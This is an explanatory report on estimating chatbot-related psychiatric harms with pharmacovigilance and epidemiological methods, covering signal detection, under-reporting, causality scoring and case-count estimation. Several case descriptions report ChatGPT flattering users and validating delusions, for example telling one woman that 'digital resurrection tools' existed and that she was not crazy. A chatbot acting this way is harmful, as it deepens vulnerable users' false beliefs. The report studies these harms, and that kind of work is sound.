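> ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (30 ÷ 170) ÷ (20 ÷ 780) ≈ 6.9

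The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number one would expect if delusions were equally common in reports about every product. Delusions make up 5% of the whole database, so the expected number for chatbot A is 5% of 200, or 10. *Molecular basis of mood and cognitive adverse events* gives the formula of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's database of drug reports:

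> IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 ÷ 10.5) ≈ 1.5

A value of 0 means the observed and expected numbers match, and each increase of 1 doubles the ratio of observed to expected. The added halves stop tiny numbers from producing huge values. For example, a single report against an expected 0.01 has an IC of 1.6, but would have an IC of 6.6 without the added halves.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set minimum criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. Chatbot A meets these criteria easily, with a chi-squared value of about 50. For the ROR, analysts commonly require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 1, and here the interval runs from 3.8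 to 12.4.

Evans and his co-authors applied the criteria to British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17%, or about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a first-pass screen. Someone then has to check whether the reaction is already known and read the individual reports.

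### Why a ratio of six is not a sixfold risk

Suppose chatbot A has 100 million users and the other chatbots have 10 million between them. The regulator has received 0.3 delusion reports per million users of chatbot A and 2 per million users of the others. Chatbot A has far fewer delusion reports per user than its competitors, but its PRR is still 6.0. The ratio is high because chatbot A's per-user rate of all other reports is even further below its competitors' rate.

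The PRR is not a relative risk, and none of the three measures can measure incidence or prove causation. Cutroneo and colleagues report that studies comparing such measures with relative risks from other research found only weak to moderate correlations, even for a restricted set of well-defined reactions. They also cite a review of 100 published disproportionality analyses, which found that many overstated the causal link or went on to compare the safety of different drugs.

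Publicity can change the numbers without any change in harm, as it did with thyroxine in New Zealand. If a news story about delusions prompts 100 more delusion reports about chatbot A, all concerning episodes that had already happened, the count rises from 30 to 130 and the total for chatbot A from 200 to 300:

| | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion share, chatbot A | 15% | 43% |
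| Proportional reporting ratio | 6.0 | 17.3 |
| Reporting odds ratio | 6.9 | 29.8 |
| Information component | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The information component hardly changes because the extra reports also raise the expected number, from 10 to 41. The expected number rises this much because the database is small and one product supplies many of the reports. In a database of millions of reports about thousands of drugs, a hundred extra would barely affect the expected number, so the information component would jump too.

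Publicity about a different harm can also hide a signal. Suppose that lawsuits over suicides prompt 1,000 extra reports of suicidal behaviour about chatbot A, and nothing else changes from the original table. The 30 delusion reports are now 2.5% of chatbot A's 1,200 reports, the same share as for the other chatbots, and the PRR falls to 1.0. Cutroneo and colleagues call this competition bias, or masking. It would be a danger for chatbots, because suicide dominates both the lawsuits and the news. Recalculating without the suicide reports brings the PRR back to 6.0.

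Recalculating the ratio each month can show whether it jumped just after a headline. Separating delayed reports from new harm also requires the date each episode began. Cutroneo and colleagues add that the latest studies find publicity less of a problem for signal detection than earlier ones did. Those studies concern drugs, which rarely get as much news coverage as ChatGPT.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

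*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The range matters more than the median to anyone estimating the true number of reactions from a count of reports, because 100 reports would imply about 560 reactions at 82%, 1,700 at 94% and 5,000 at 98%.

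Serious reactions are somewhat more likely to be reported, but not in every setting. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. In the general practice studies that made the comparison, doctors failed to report 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones. In hospitals, 95% of serious reactions still went unreported.

Reporting rates vary just as much in other studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. National and single-hospital figures are not strictly comparable, but a correction factor based on the Canadian rate would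 have overstated the number of cases at the Australian centre about eighteenfold.

*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, a more recent study, still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and notes that it may differ between drugs. It also notes that reports to the European database have increased, mainly because patients and relatives reported more non-serious reactions after legal changes took effect in 2012. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review that found under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

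Disproportionality analysis can tolerate a lot of underreporting. If people report 6% of every kind of harm for every product, the missing 94% cancels out. The reporting odds ratio can also tolerate some uneven reporting. If chatbot A's users report everything twice as often as other users, a and b both double and the ratio stays at 6.9. If people are ten times as likely to report delusions as other harms, whatever the product, a and c both grow tenfold and the ratio is again unchanged. The PRR, however, falls to 3.1. The reporting odds ratio is biased when people become more likely to report one particular harm for one particular product, as a news story about ChatGPT and delusions would encourage them to do.

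The 94% figure for under-reporting probably does not apply to chatbots. A doctor puzzled by a rash can check the patient's list of medicines, but no such list includes a chatbot. Under-reporting of chatbot harms would therefore probably be worse at first, even with a good reporting system.

### What reports about AI lack

Any reports that name a product and an event can be counted in a two-by-two table, but the result is useful only if different people describe the same thing in the same way. Reports about AI fail to meet this condition in several ways.

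Voluntary reports of AI harms have no common form. Drug companies and regulators, by contrast, exchange cases using an international standard that fixes the data elements of a report, listed as E2B(R3) in EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that population-level analysis of AI incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system, and lists how to balance fixed categories with free description as an open question. For a chatbot harm, the essential fields would include when the use and the symptoms each began, whether the person stopped using the chatbot, and what else was happening, such as drug use or lost sleep.

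Dates and ages would also help catch duplicates, which Cutroneo and colleagues describe as a serious problem in the US drug database. Several clinicians treated the woman who believed she was talking to her dead brother through ChatGPT, and each could have reported her case. If 10 of chatbot A's 30 delusion reports were duplicates, its PRR would drop from 6.0 to 4.2.

Reports of AI harms also lack a suitable coding dictionary. Drug regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) to turn a reporter's words into standard terms. It can code a delusion well enough, whatever the suspected cause, but it is less suited to a teenager who has stopped seeing friends because she prefers her chatbot. Two coders might file her case under different terms or leave it out. Even with drug reports, analysts have to decide whether to count related terms together, such as MedDRA's separate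 terms for acute and subacute kidney injury.

Product identifiers are a bigger problem. A box of tablets carries a name, a strength and a batch number, but the name "ChatGPT" has covered a series of models, and a user may not notice when one replaces another. The woman in the report by Pierre and colleagues was using GPT-4o before her first episode. By the second, three months later, the service had automatically moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". If reports of the two episodes named only ChatGPT, both models would be counted as one product. Users also customise the product. This woman named the chatbot Alfred and instructed it to act as a particular kind of therapist, and a version number would not show that.

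Dose has no obvious equivalent for chatbots either. Hours and messages are easy to count, but the effect presumably depends on what the chatbot wrote. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin describe a transcript in which ChatGPT told the British patient to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but also assured him that his brain was "finally unboxed". Counting messages would treat the good advice and the flattery as the same exposure.

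Finally, there is no suitable comparison group. Comparing chatbot A with other chatbots can reveal a problem only if it is worse in chatbot A. If delusions made up 15% of the reports about every chatbot, the PRR would be 1.0 for all of them. Comparing chatbots with medicines would inflate the PRR for psychiatric events, because chatbots do not directly cause rashes or nausea and so psychiatric events would make up most of their reports. If delusions made up 0.1% of drug reports, even the "other chatbots" in the example, at 2.5%, would have a PRR of 25.

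Cutroneo and colleagues describe a similar problem with cancer drugs. A sign that a cancer drug damages the heart can disappear if analysts compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too. They advise starting with the full database and then trying narrower comparisons. For AI, a full database would need to include products such as search engines, social media and video games, but nobody collects comparable reports about those.

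### Proposals for a reporting system

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a "critical first step" towards using data to judge regulation. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) offer a more detailed design based on American systems for drugs, aviation, cars and cybersecurity. A law or agency would have to decide which events to report, what information to include, who reports, how soon, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. They recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting users and others report the rest voluntarily.

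They favor starting narrowly because vague criteria fill a system with low-quality reports. They also stress protecting people who report. In the US aviation safety system, for example, a pilot who reports a mistake can avoid having a flying certificate suspended. A psychiatrist would need a lawful way to report a patient's chatbot use without breaking confidentiality, rather than that kind of immunity.

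Under this design, detecting most psychiatric harm would probably depend on voluntary reports. Reporting would first be mandatory for safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by an AI system and security breaches, and a slowly worsening delusion fits none of these well. Voluntary reporting would then have all the problems of spontaneous drug reporting, including under-reporting, which misses 94% of cases.

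*Digital Adverse Events* comes closer to supplying a dictionary. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome, such as a cognitive, emotional or behavioural one, that is "temporally associated" with using a digital system. These events range from psychosis to emotional dependence and social withdrawal. The paper classifies each event by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. It also suggests the name "digital psychopathovigilance" for systematically identifying and studying such events.

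The definition borrows a distinction from drug safety. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* explains that an adverse event only has to follow the use of a medicine, while an adverse drug reaction also requires a reasonable suspicion that the medicine caused it. A clinician could therefore report a patient's delusions without deciding whether ChatGPT caused them. But the second axis, presumed mechanism, does require a causal judgement, and two clinicians might judge the same patient very differently. Some of the listed outcomes, such as social withdrawal, are so common that many cases would follow chatbot use by coincidence.

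Some existing channels have begun to accept reports about AI. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its network to health providers who want to report AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (MHRA, 2025) describes new guidance from Britain's medicines and devices regulator. Its examples of serious incidents include therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. The guidance is for manufacturers of software that counts as a medical device, so it would cover a therapy app sold as treatment but not usually a general chatbot.

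The same document cites a review of trials of digital mental health tools, which found that only 26% of the trials reported adverse events in their main publication. Researchers in a trial know who used the product and can ask every participant about harm. If so few trials report adverse events under these conditions, a lack of reports from users of ordinary chatbots is even weaker evidence of safety.

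### Where the drug analogy misleads

Unlike a tablet's ingredients, a chatbot's replies depend on the user. The woman in the report by Pierre and colleagues pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It first warned her that it could not replace him, but after she supplied more details, it described "digital resurrection tools" and told her that she was not crazy. She helped produce the replies that then encouraged her, so it makes little sense to ask what dose of ChatGPT she received.

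Illness can increase chatbot use, and drug researchers face a similar problem. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so people who take diabetes drugs would have more pancreatitis than others even if the drugs were harmless. Drug researchers deal with this by comparing diabetes drugs with one another. Researchers could also compare chatbots that attract similar users, but they would miss any harm that those chatbots share.

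The type of harm is a more serious obstacle. Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports well suited to events that are rare and often caused by drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. They recommend healthcare databases for events that are common anyway, such as heart disease and cancer. A delusion has many possible causes, and most people who report one will be unable to rule out causes other than AI.

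The existing reporting system for drugs can record some harms from AI advice, namely the adverse drug reactions that *When generative AI goes off the rails* (2026) discusses. A doctor could report the patient who took sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion, although the table would list bromide as the product, not the chatbot.

The two-by-two table can still be used, because it requires no theory of how a product causes harm. If one version of a chatbot began to draw six times the usual share of delusion reports within weeks of its release, a regulator would have good reason to demand the company's data, even though the reports would not prove that the version was dangerous. Vanderbilt's records contain far too few cases to have given such an early warning.

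### Judging a single case

Once there is a signal, reviewers have to decide whether the product is likely to have caused the event in each report. Many use the categories of the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, known as WHO-UMC. In simplified form:

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible improvement, and recurrence on resuming if needed |
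| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Reasonable improvement |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | No requirement |

"Certain" also requires an event that is specific and well recognised as a reaction. Two other categories cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess.

The Naranjo scale, from 1981, uses points instead. The assessor answers ten questions, and the total can range from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

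Such judgements are fallible even when experts make them with full records. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a large trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug. Investigators who did not know which patients were receiving the drug judged that the treatment had caused five deaths, but three of those five patients had been taking a placebo. WHO-UMC categories and Naranjo scores make reviewers more consistent by having them consider the same questions, but they cannot show what would have happened without the exposure.

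The case described by Pierre and colleagues is a good test because it includes chat logs, two episodes and careful notes on treatment. The timing is consistent with the chatbot playing a part. The woman had no history of psychosis, started using GPT-4o after 36 hours with little sleep, and entered hospital with delusions after another sleepless night of talking to it. But she was already short of sleep and taking methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, before she started using the chatbot.

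Her improvement is harder to interpret. The delusions cleared within a week in hospital, where doctors withheld methylphenidate, reduced her antidepressant and gave her antipsychotic drugs. Any of these changes could have helped, as could sleep or a break from ChatGPT, though Pierre and colleagues do not report whether she stopped using it on the ward.

The delusions returned three months later, after she had resumed using ChatGPT. In drug safety, recurrence after a patient resumes a medicine is some of the best evidence of causation that a single case can offer. But by then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted methylphenidate and the antidepressant, she had lost sleep again while travelling, and she was using a different model of the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which they regard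 as support for the view that her use of it was coincidental.

The Naranjo scale makes the problem of other causes easy to see, because an assessor can score the stimulant as well. This is a generous scoring for both:

| Question | ChatGPT | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | 0 | 1 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | 2 | 2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | 1 | 1 |
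| Did it recur on resuming? | 2 | 2 |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | −1 |
| Is there objective confirmation of the event? | 1 | 1 |
| Four other questions (placebo, blood level, dose, past reactions) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

ChatGPT and the stimulant both count as probable causes, and the stimulant scores higher because psychosis is a known reaction to it. The two could have acted together, so one being a probable cause does not rule out the other. A stricter assessor would remove ChatGPT's point for improvement, since nobody recorded that she stopped using it, and its two points for recurrence, since the second episode had other triggers. That would leave 2 points, or "possible". Under the WHO-UMC categories, "possible" fits best even without those deductions, because sleep loss and the stimulant could also explain her illness.

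The British patient's case gives a similar result with less information. His transcript begins after his drug use. His doctors restricted his access to ChatGPT while treating him with an antipsychotic and helping him sleep. He later cut down his chatbot use and stayed away from psychedelics, so there was no recurrence to examine. Doctors could not ethically ask such a patient to resume the conversations to see if he became ill again.

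Neither method uses the chat logs, the most informative evidence in these cases. A delusion can repeat a chatbot's own words, a kind of evidence that a drug rash doesn't provide. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that ChatGPT had a "facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode, a stronger conclusion than timing alone could support. A version of the Naranjo scale for chatbots could add a question about whether a false belief began with the user or the chatbot. This woman seems to have come up with the idea that her brother had left a digital version of himself, but the claim that technology could bring him back came from ChatGPT.

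## Estimating the cases that were never recorded

Reviewers see only the cases that someone reported, however carefully they judge each one. Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases were missed by comparing two lists of cases, dividing a count by the chance that a case gets recorded, or asking people about everyone they know. Each method relies on assumptions, and for chatbot harms those assumptions largely determine the estimate.

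### Overlap between two lists

Capture–recapture began as a way to count animals. A biologist catches 38 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 25 fish, and 5 of them are marked. The first catch therefore seems to have taken about a fifth of the fish, so the lake holds roughly 38 ÷ 0.2 = 190.

With patients, two lists replace the two catches. Suppose a helpline in Central Denmark had kept a list of 25 people harmed by chatbots, and 5 of them were also among the 38 in the psychiatric records. The simple estimate would again be 190, but it tends to be too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's estimator corrects most of this by adding one to each number:

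> estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1 = 39 × 26 ÷ 6 − 1 = 168

The two lists name 58 different people, so about 110 would be on neither. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 100 to 320, because the estimate depends so heavily on the five people in the overlap:

| People on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 337 |
| 5 | 168 |
| 8 | 112 |

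Matching errors can easily cause differences this large. If the helpline knew three of the five callers only by a nickname, investigators would find two matches and estimate 337 cases. If they instead mistook three other callers for patients on the first list, they would find eight matches and estimate 112 cases.

The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. They are not independent if, for example, a psychiatrist writes a note about a chatbot and then gives the family the helpline's number. The extra overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate is too low. Less often, being on one list makes a person less likely to be on the other, as when a lawyer tells a family to stop discussing the case, and the estimate is then too high.

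Equal catchability is the hardest assumption to defend. On at least one of the lists, every case should have about the same chance of appearing. But someone who is arrested in the street while shouting about ChatGPT is likely to end up on almost any list, and someone who quietly stops seeing friends may end up on none. Here is an invented population with 50 conspicuous cases and 1,000 quiet ones:

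| | True cases | First list | Second list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Quiet | 1,000 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,050 | 38 | 25 | 8 |

Although the lists are independent within each group, Chapman's estimator gives 112, about a tenth of the true total, because all the overlap comes from the conspicuous cases. Statisticians could use a third list to model some of the dependence that arises when the groups are combined, but more lists would not help them count people who had no chance of appearing on any list.

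The existing lists are poorly suited to estimating how many cases were never recorded. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both draw on the news, so their overlap would mostly reflect how thoroughly each covers the same newspapers. Matching their entries would also be difficult, because one entry can stand for any number of people. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so many harms go unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Using these databases to set a lower bound is safer than using them to estimate the cases both missed.

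The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected a more promising list. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. A second list needs to include people who never came to a psychiatrist's attention, and many of those affected may not have. But only 26 reports came from Europe, and the group removed all identifying details before passing the reports on, so nobody could match them to hospital records. Asking on the form for consent to link each report to health records would solve the matching problem.

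### Dividing by the chance of detection

Bias analysis needs only one list. The investigator chooses plausible values for the errors in the count and works out what each would imply:

> estimated cases = recorded cases × share that are true cases ÷ probability that a true case is recorded

One apparent way to estimate the probability that the Danish notes recorded a case of harm is to count how often they mention chatbot use at all. They mention it for 126 of the 53,974 patients. If 30% of the patients used chatbots, there were about 16,200 users, and the notes documented only 0.78% of them. Dividing the 38 recorded cases by 0.78% gives about 4,900 harmed patients.

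The 30% was a guess, but it happens to match a figure since measured in Germany. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed first-time visitors to a university hospital's psychotherapy clinic between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 patients who answered, 245 (30.1%) had at some point consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Another 236 skipped the question, but a model based on their age, sex and diagnoses predicted nearly the same share for them.

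The agreement does not settle the Danish figure. The German patients came later, when more people were using chatbots, and the question left out anyone who used one only for recipes or homework. Their clinic also concentrates on conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders, while the Danish records cover all of psychiatry. Use of any kind could be higher. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots. Here is the same calculation with three different shares:

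| Patients who used chatbots | Number of users | Users with a mention in the notes | Estimated harmed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,400 | 2.3% | 1,600 |
| 30.1% (German clinic) | 16,300 | 0.8% | 4,900 |
| 50% | 27,000 | 0.5% | 8,100 |

In every row, 30% of the users have been harmed, because the calculation applies the harmful share of the mentions (38 of 126) to all users. This assumes that staff are as likely to record a delusion fed by ChatGPT as a harmless use, such as a request for a recipe. They are almost certainly more likely to record harm, so 4,900 is probably far too high.

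If staff noted between 10% and 50% of the harms, the 38 cases would represent between 76 and 380. Both percentages are guesses, but the surveys of disclosure and the Vanderbilt keyword data offer some help with the individual steps:

| Probability among harmed patients in care | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff learn about the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Staff write it down | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
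| The search terms match the note | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.024 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Estimated harmed patients | 1,600 | 230 | 56 |

The middle value in the first row comes from the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, in which 36% of chatbot users who were in treatment had told their therapist. The low value is based on McBain and colleagues' survey of young Americans, in which only 16.4% had told any trusted adult. The high value allows for relatives who tell the staff themselves. The low value for the search comes from Vanderbilt, where "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword in 54% of the AI psychosis cases. The values for writing it down are not based on data.

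All three probabilities are unlikely to be at their lowest together, so 1,600 is an extreme figure. But the table shows that the share of harms recorded could be below 10%.

All these estimates treat the 38 as true cases, although the researchers claimed only that chatbot use may have contributed. If it harmed only half of them, the range of 76 to 380 would fall to 38 to 190. If it harmed very few, the true total could be below 38. The records therefore give little information about the total. Searching more of them would not help much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the probability of detection.

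### Asking people about those they know

After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, the anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues wanted to know how many people had died. They asked residents how many of the dead they had known. Laga, Bao and Niu (2020), in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method*, trace the network scale-up method to this work. Researchers have since used it to estimate numbers of drug users, sex workers and children hospitalised for choking. The formula assumes that a group makes up the same share of people's acquaintances as it does of the population:

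> share of the population = cases known to respondents ÷ total number of people respondents know

Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers also ask about groups of known size. If 1.3% of Americans are called Michael, someone who knows two Michaels probably knows about 150 people.

Scott Alexander's 2025 survey for Astral Codex Ten applied a version of this method to AI psychosis. It counted 77 cases among the contacts of 4,156 readers. It assumed that each reader had 100 close friends and 50 relatives and co-workers, for a total of 623,400 contacts, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 8,000. The standard error formula from Laga and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 6,600, but that interval covers only chance.

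Alexander's checks with Michaels and twins also show that an error in the assumed 150 contacts would matter little. Readers' answers implied rates of 1.2% for Michaels and 0.3% for twins, compared with known rates of 1.3% and 0.4%. Matching the known rates would require a network of about 138 people for Michaels or 113 for twins, which would change the estimate to 1 in 7,500 or 1 in 6,100.

Whether readers knew which of their contacts were ill matters much more. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014) uses the term "transmission error" for this kind of missing knowledge. In one study that Laga and colleagues describe, people with HIV said only 49% of their relatives knew about it. If readers knew of only about half the cases among their contacts, the true rate would be about 1 in 4,000.

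The people these estimates most need to count may also be the most likely to conceal their AI use. *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, found that people with higher scores for delusional thinking were more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used AI (a correlation of 0.42). Alexander accepts that his figure covers only psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

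Other errors push the estimate up. Laga and colleagues report that people usually overcount their contacts in small groups. Readers also had to make a diagnosis that psychiatrists find difficult. Alexander could code 66 of their descriptions:

| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
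| Had no known risk factor and became somewhat eccentric | 16 |
| Had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic | 6 |
| Did not seem psychotic, for example a romance with a chatbot | 6 |

A third of the coded cases (22 of 66) were eccentric or not psychotic at all. Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of his overall yearly rate because only six of the 60 relevant cases met the strict definition. With so few cases, chance alone could put his strict estimate at half or double the true rate.

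The strict group also depends on what readers knew about the people they described. A reader whose friend had never mentioned a bipolar diagnosis would have described the friend as a healthy person who suddenly became ill. The strict definition also leaves out anyone whose existing psychosis got worse, which is the most common kind of harm in the clinical records. The strict rate might interest a healthy person deciding whether to use a chatbot, but it would badly understate the harm to patients.

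Readers of a blog that often discusses AI are unusual, and their friends probably are too. Alexander thought this could bias the result in either direction. Readers use AI more than most people but also understand it better, and their friends and relatives are less unusual than they are. As an example of how an unrepresentative sample can distort an estimate, Laga and colleagues describe a study that interviewed only Florida residents and produced an unusually high national estimate for HIV. Alexander found no difference between American and other readers, which is mildly reassuring about geography but not about the other ways his readers differ from most people.

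He also considered whether readers with the same friends might have counted one case twice. A shared friend also appears twice in the 623,400, so double counting makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

The time period is a bigger weakness. Alexander treated the result as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, but readers could report any case since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be about 1 in 16,000. He offered his figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate when nobody else had attempted one, and it is reasonably good for that purpose.

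### Asking users about themselves

Surveys that ask people directly about harm give far higher figures. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, which the charity commissioned in late 2025. In the poll, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those, 11% said this had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions. That is 4% of the whole sample, more than 300 times Alexander's rate.

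A figure of 4% is hard to believe if it refers to psychotic illness. It is about five times the share of the world's population with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and most people with those illnesses had presumably not been harmed by a chatbot. Some respondents may have ticked boxes carelessly. The four harms in the poll drew almost identical answers (11%, 11%, 9% and 11%), even though getting harmful information about suicide is very different from feeling more anxious. But carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, an American survey, Buck and Maheux (2026) excluded 4.4% of participants for failing attention checks. Even if a similar share of the British chatbot users had ticked the psychosis box without reading it, more than half of the 11% would remain.

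Many of the others probably meant something milder than psychosis. Buck and Maheux surveyed 18- to 25-year-olds recruited online in July 2025 and asked those who had used chatbots about experiences such as paranoid thoughts about AI or using it to support a grandiose belief. Among participants whose questionnaire scores suggested a raised risk of psychosis, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed, depending on the item. These symptoms range from odd ideas to severe illness, and few of the participants would have needed hospital treatment. Researchers cannot use a survey to tell odd ideas from severe illness unless they also ask how firmly people held the belief and what happened to them as a result.

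The definition of harm matters just as much in a clinic. Of the 197 German patients who answered a question about using a chatbot in a personal crisis, 82 had done so and found it unhelpful. Counting all 82 as harmed would give a rate of 42%, but a chatbot can be unhelpful without making a patient worse.

Physical harm is even less well covered. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a British survey by Uswitch, a price comparison service, in which 23% of AI users said that wrong chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. If the 24% who named a health scare are 24% of that group, about 5.5% of AI users had one. A scare could mean a dangerous delay in treatment or worry over a harmless mole, and the published results do not distinguish between them.

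Questions about other people also get very different answers depending on their wording. In CIP's survey, 13.7% of respondents reported seeing AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality, while only 1.7% of Alexander's readers reported a case of AI psychosis in a much wider circle. If we guess that each CIP respondent had ten people in mind, the 13.7% would imply that about 1 in 70 of those people was affected. The two surveys probably measured different things, since "reality-distorting effects" can include a friend who trusts ChatGPT too much about history. CIP's sample was only partly representative.

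A survey of users can also miss severe cases because people in the middle of a delusion do not usually think they have one. Published totals from the Human Line Project's reports imply that 60% of the accounts by relatives and others described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of the accounts by the affected people. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people with less insight may be less able to recognise or report what happened to them. They also point out that the cases relatives report may be more severe.

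The two sets of reports also differ for reasons unrelated to illness. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7% of the first-hand accounts but only 8.9% of the second-hand ones. The form for relatives never asked about diagnoses, so this gap doesn't show that relatives mostly report people who had been healthy.

Two raters with clinical experience often disagreed about whether a report described delusions, agreeing in 70.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.52. After a third rater settled the disagreements, 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%) counted as describing delusions. Morrin and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate prevalence, since everyone in the sample had come forward to report a harm.

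### Reports that have not arrived yet

Some missing cases are only late. If researchers know how long reports normally take, they can scale up the counts for recent months, a method called nowcasting:

> expected final count = reports so far ÷ share of reports that normally arrive within that time

If 12 people have reported episodes that began last month, and 40% of reports normally arrive within a month, the final count for that month should be about 30.

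The right correction depends on the type of harm. Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021, compared with an average of 170 days for self-driving cars. The delay for chatbot delusions is probably closer to that for self-driving cars, because a family may need months to understand what happened.

Delays in reporting could explain part of the pattern in the Human Line Project's data. Among the 86 reports that gave a date, most of the harms began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI acknowledged excessive flattery in GPT-4o and introduced memory across chats, but they add that growing use could also explain the timing. The form closed on 2 February 2026. Someone whose delusions began in December had at most two months to recover enough to report them, and a relative had no longer than that to find the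 form, so the apparent decline at the end of 2025 may not be real.

Nowcasting also assumes that the reporting delay stays the same. If a famous lawsuit prompts families to report after two months instead of six, the correction will scale up the early reports as if many more were still to come, and predict a false surge in harm. Nowcasting can also add only cases that someone would eventually have reported.

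## Study designs that measure incidence directly

To measure incidence, researchers have to record AI use and illness in a defined group of people, whether or not anyone suspects a connection. Epidemiologists have several designs that do this, and each corrects errors at a different step between a harm occurring and its being counted. As of early December 2026, none appears to have produced an incidence figure for chatbot harms.

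### Asking every patient

The easiest fix is to ask every new patient about AI on the intake form. Diel and colleagues did this at the German psychotherapy clinic, where about 30% of the 812 patients had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The share was similar among patients who had never had psychotherapy (27.3%) and those currently in it (31.6%).

Of the 217 users who gave a frequency for the past three months, 69 had used a chatbot once, 118 weekly and 30 daily. Thirty-nine users had found a chatbot helpful in a personal crisis, and about twice as many had found it unhelpful. A hundred users described their experiences in their own words. Seventeen had used a chatbot in acute distress or while having suicidal thoughts, and four had used one to count calories or lose weight, including one who mentioned having bulimia.

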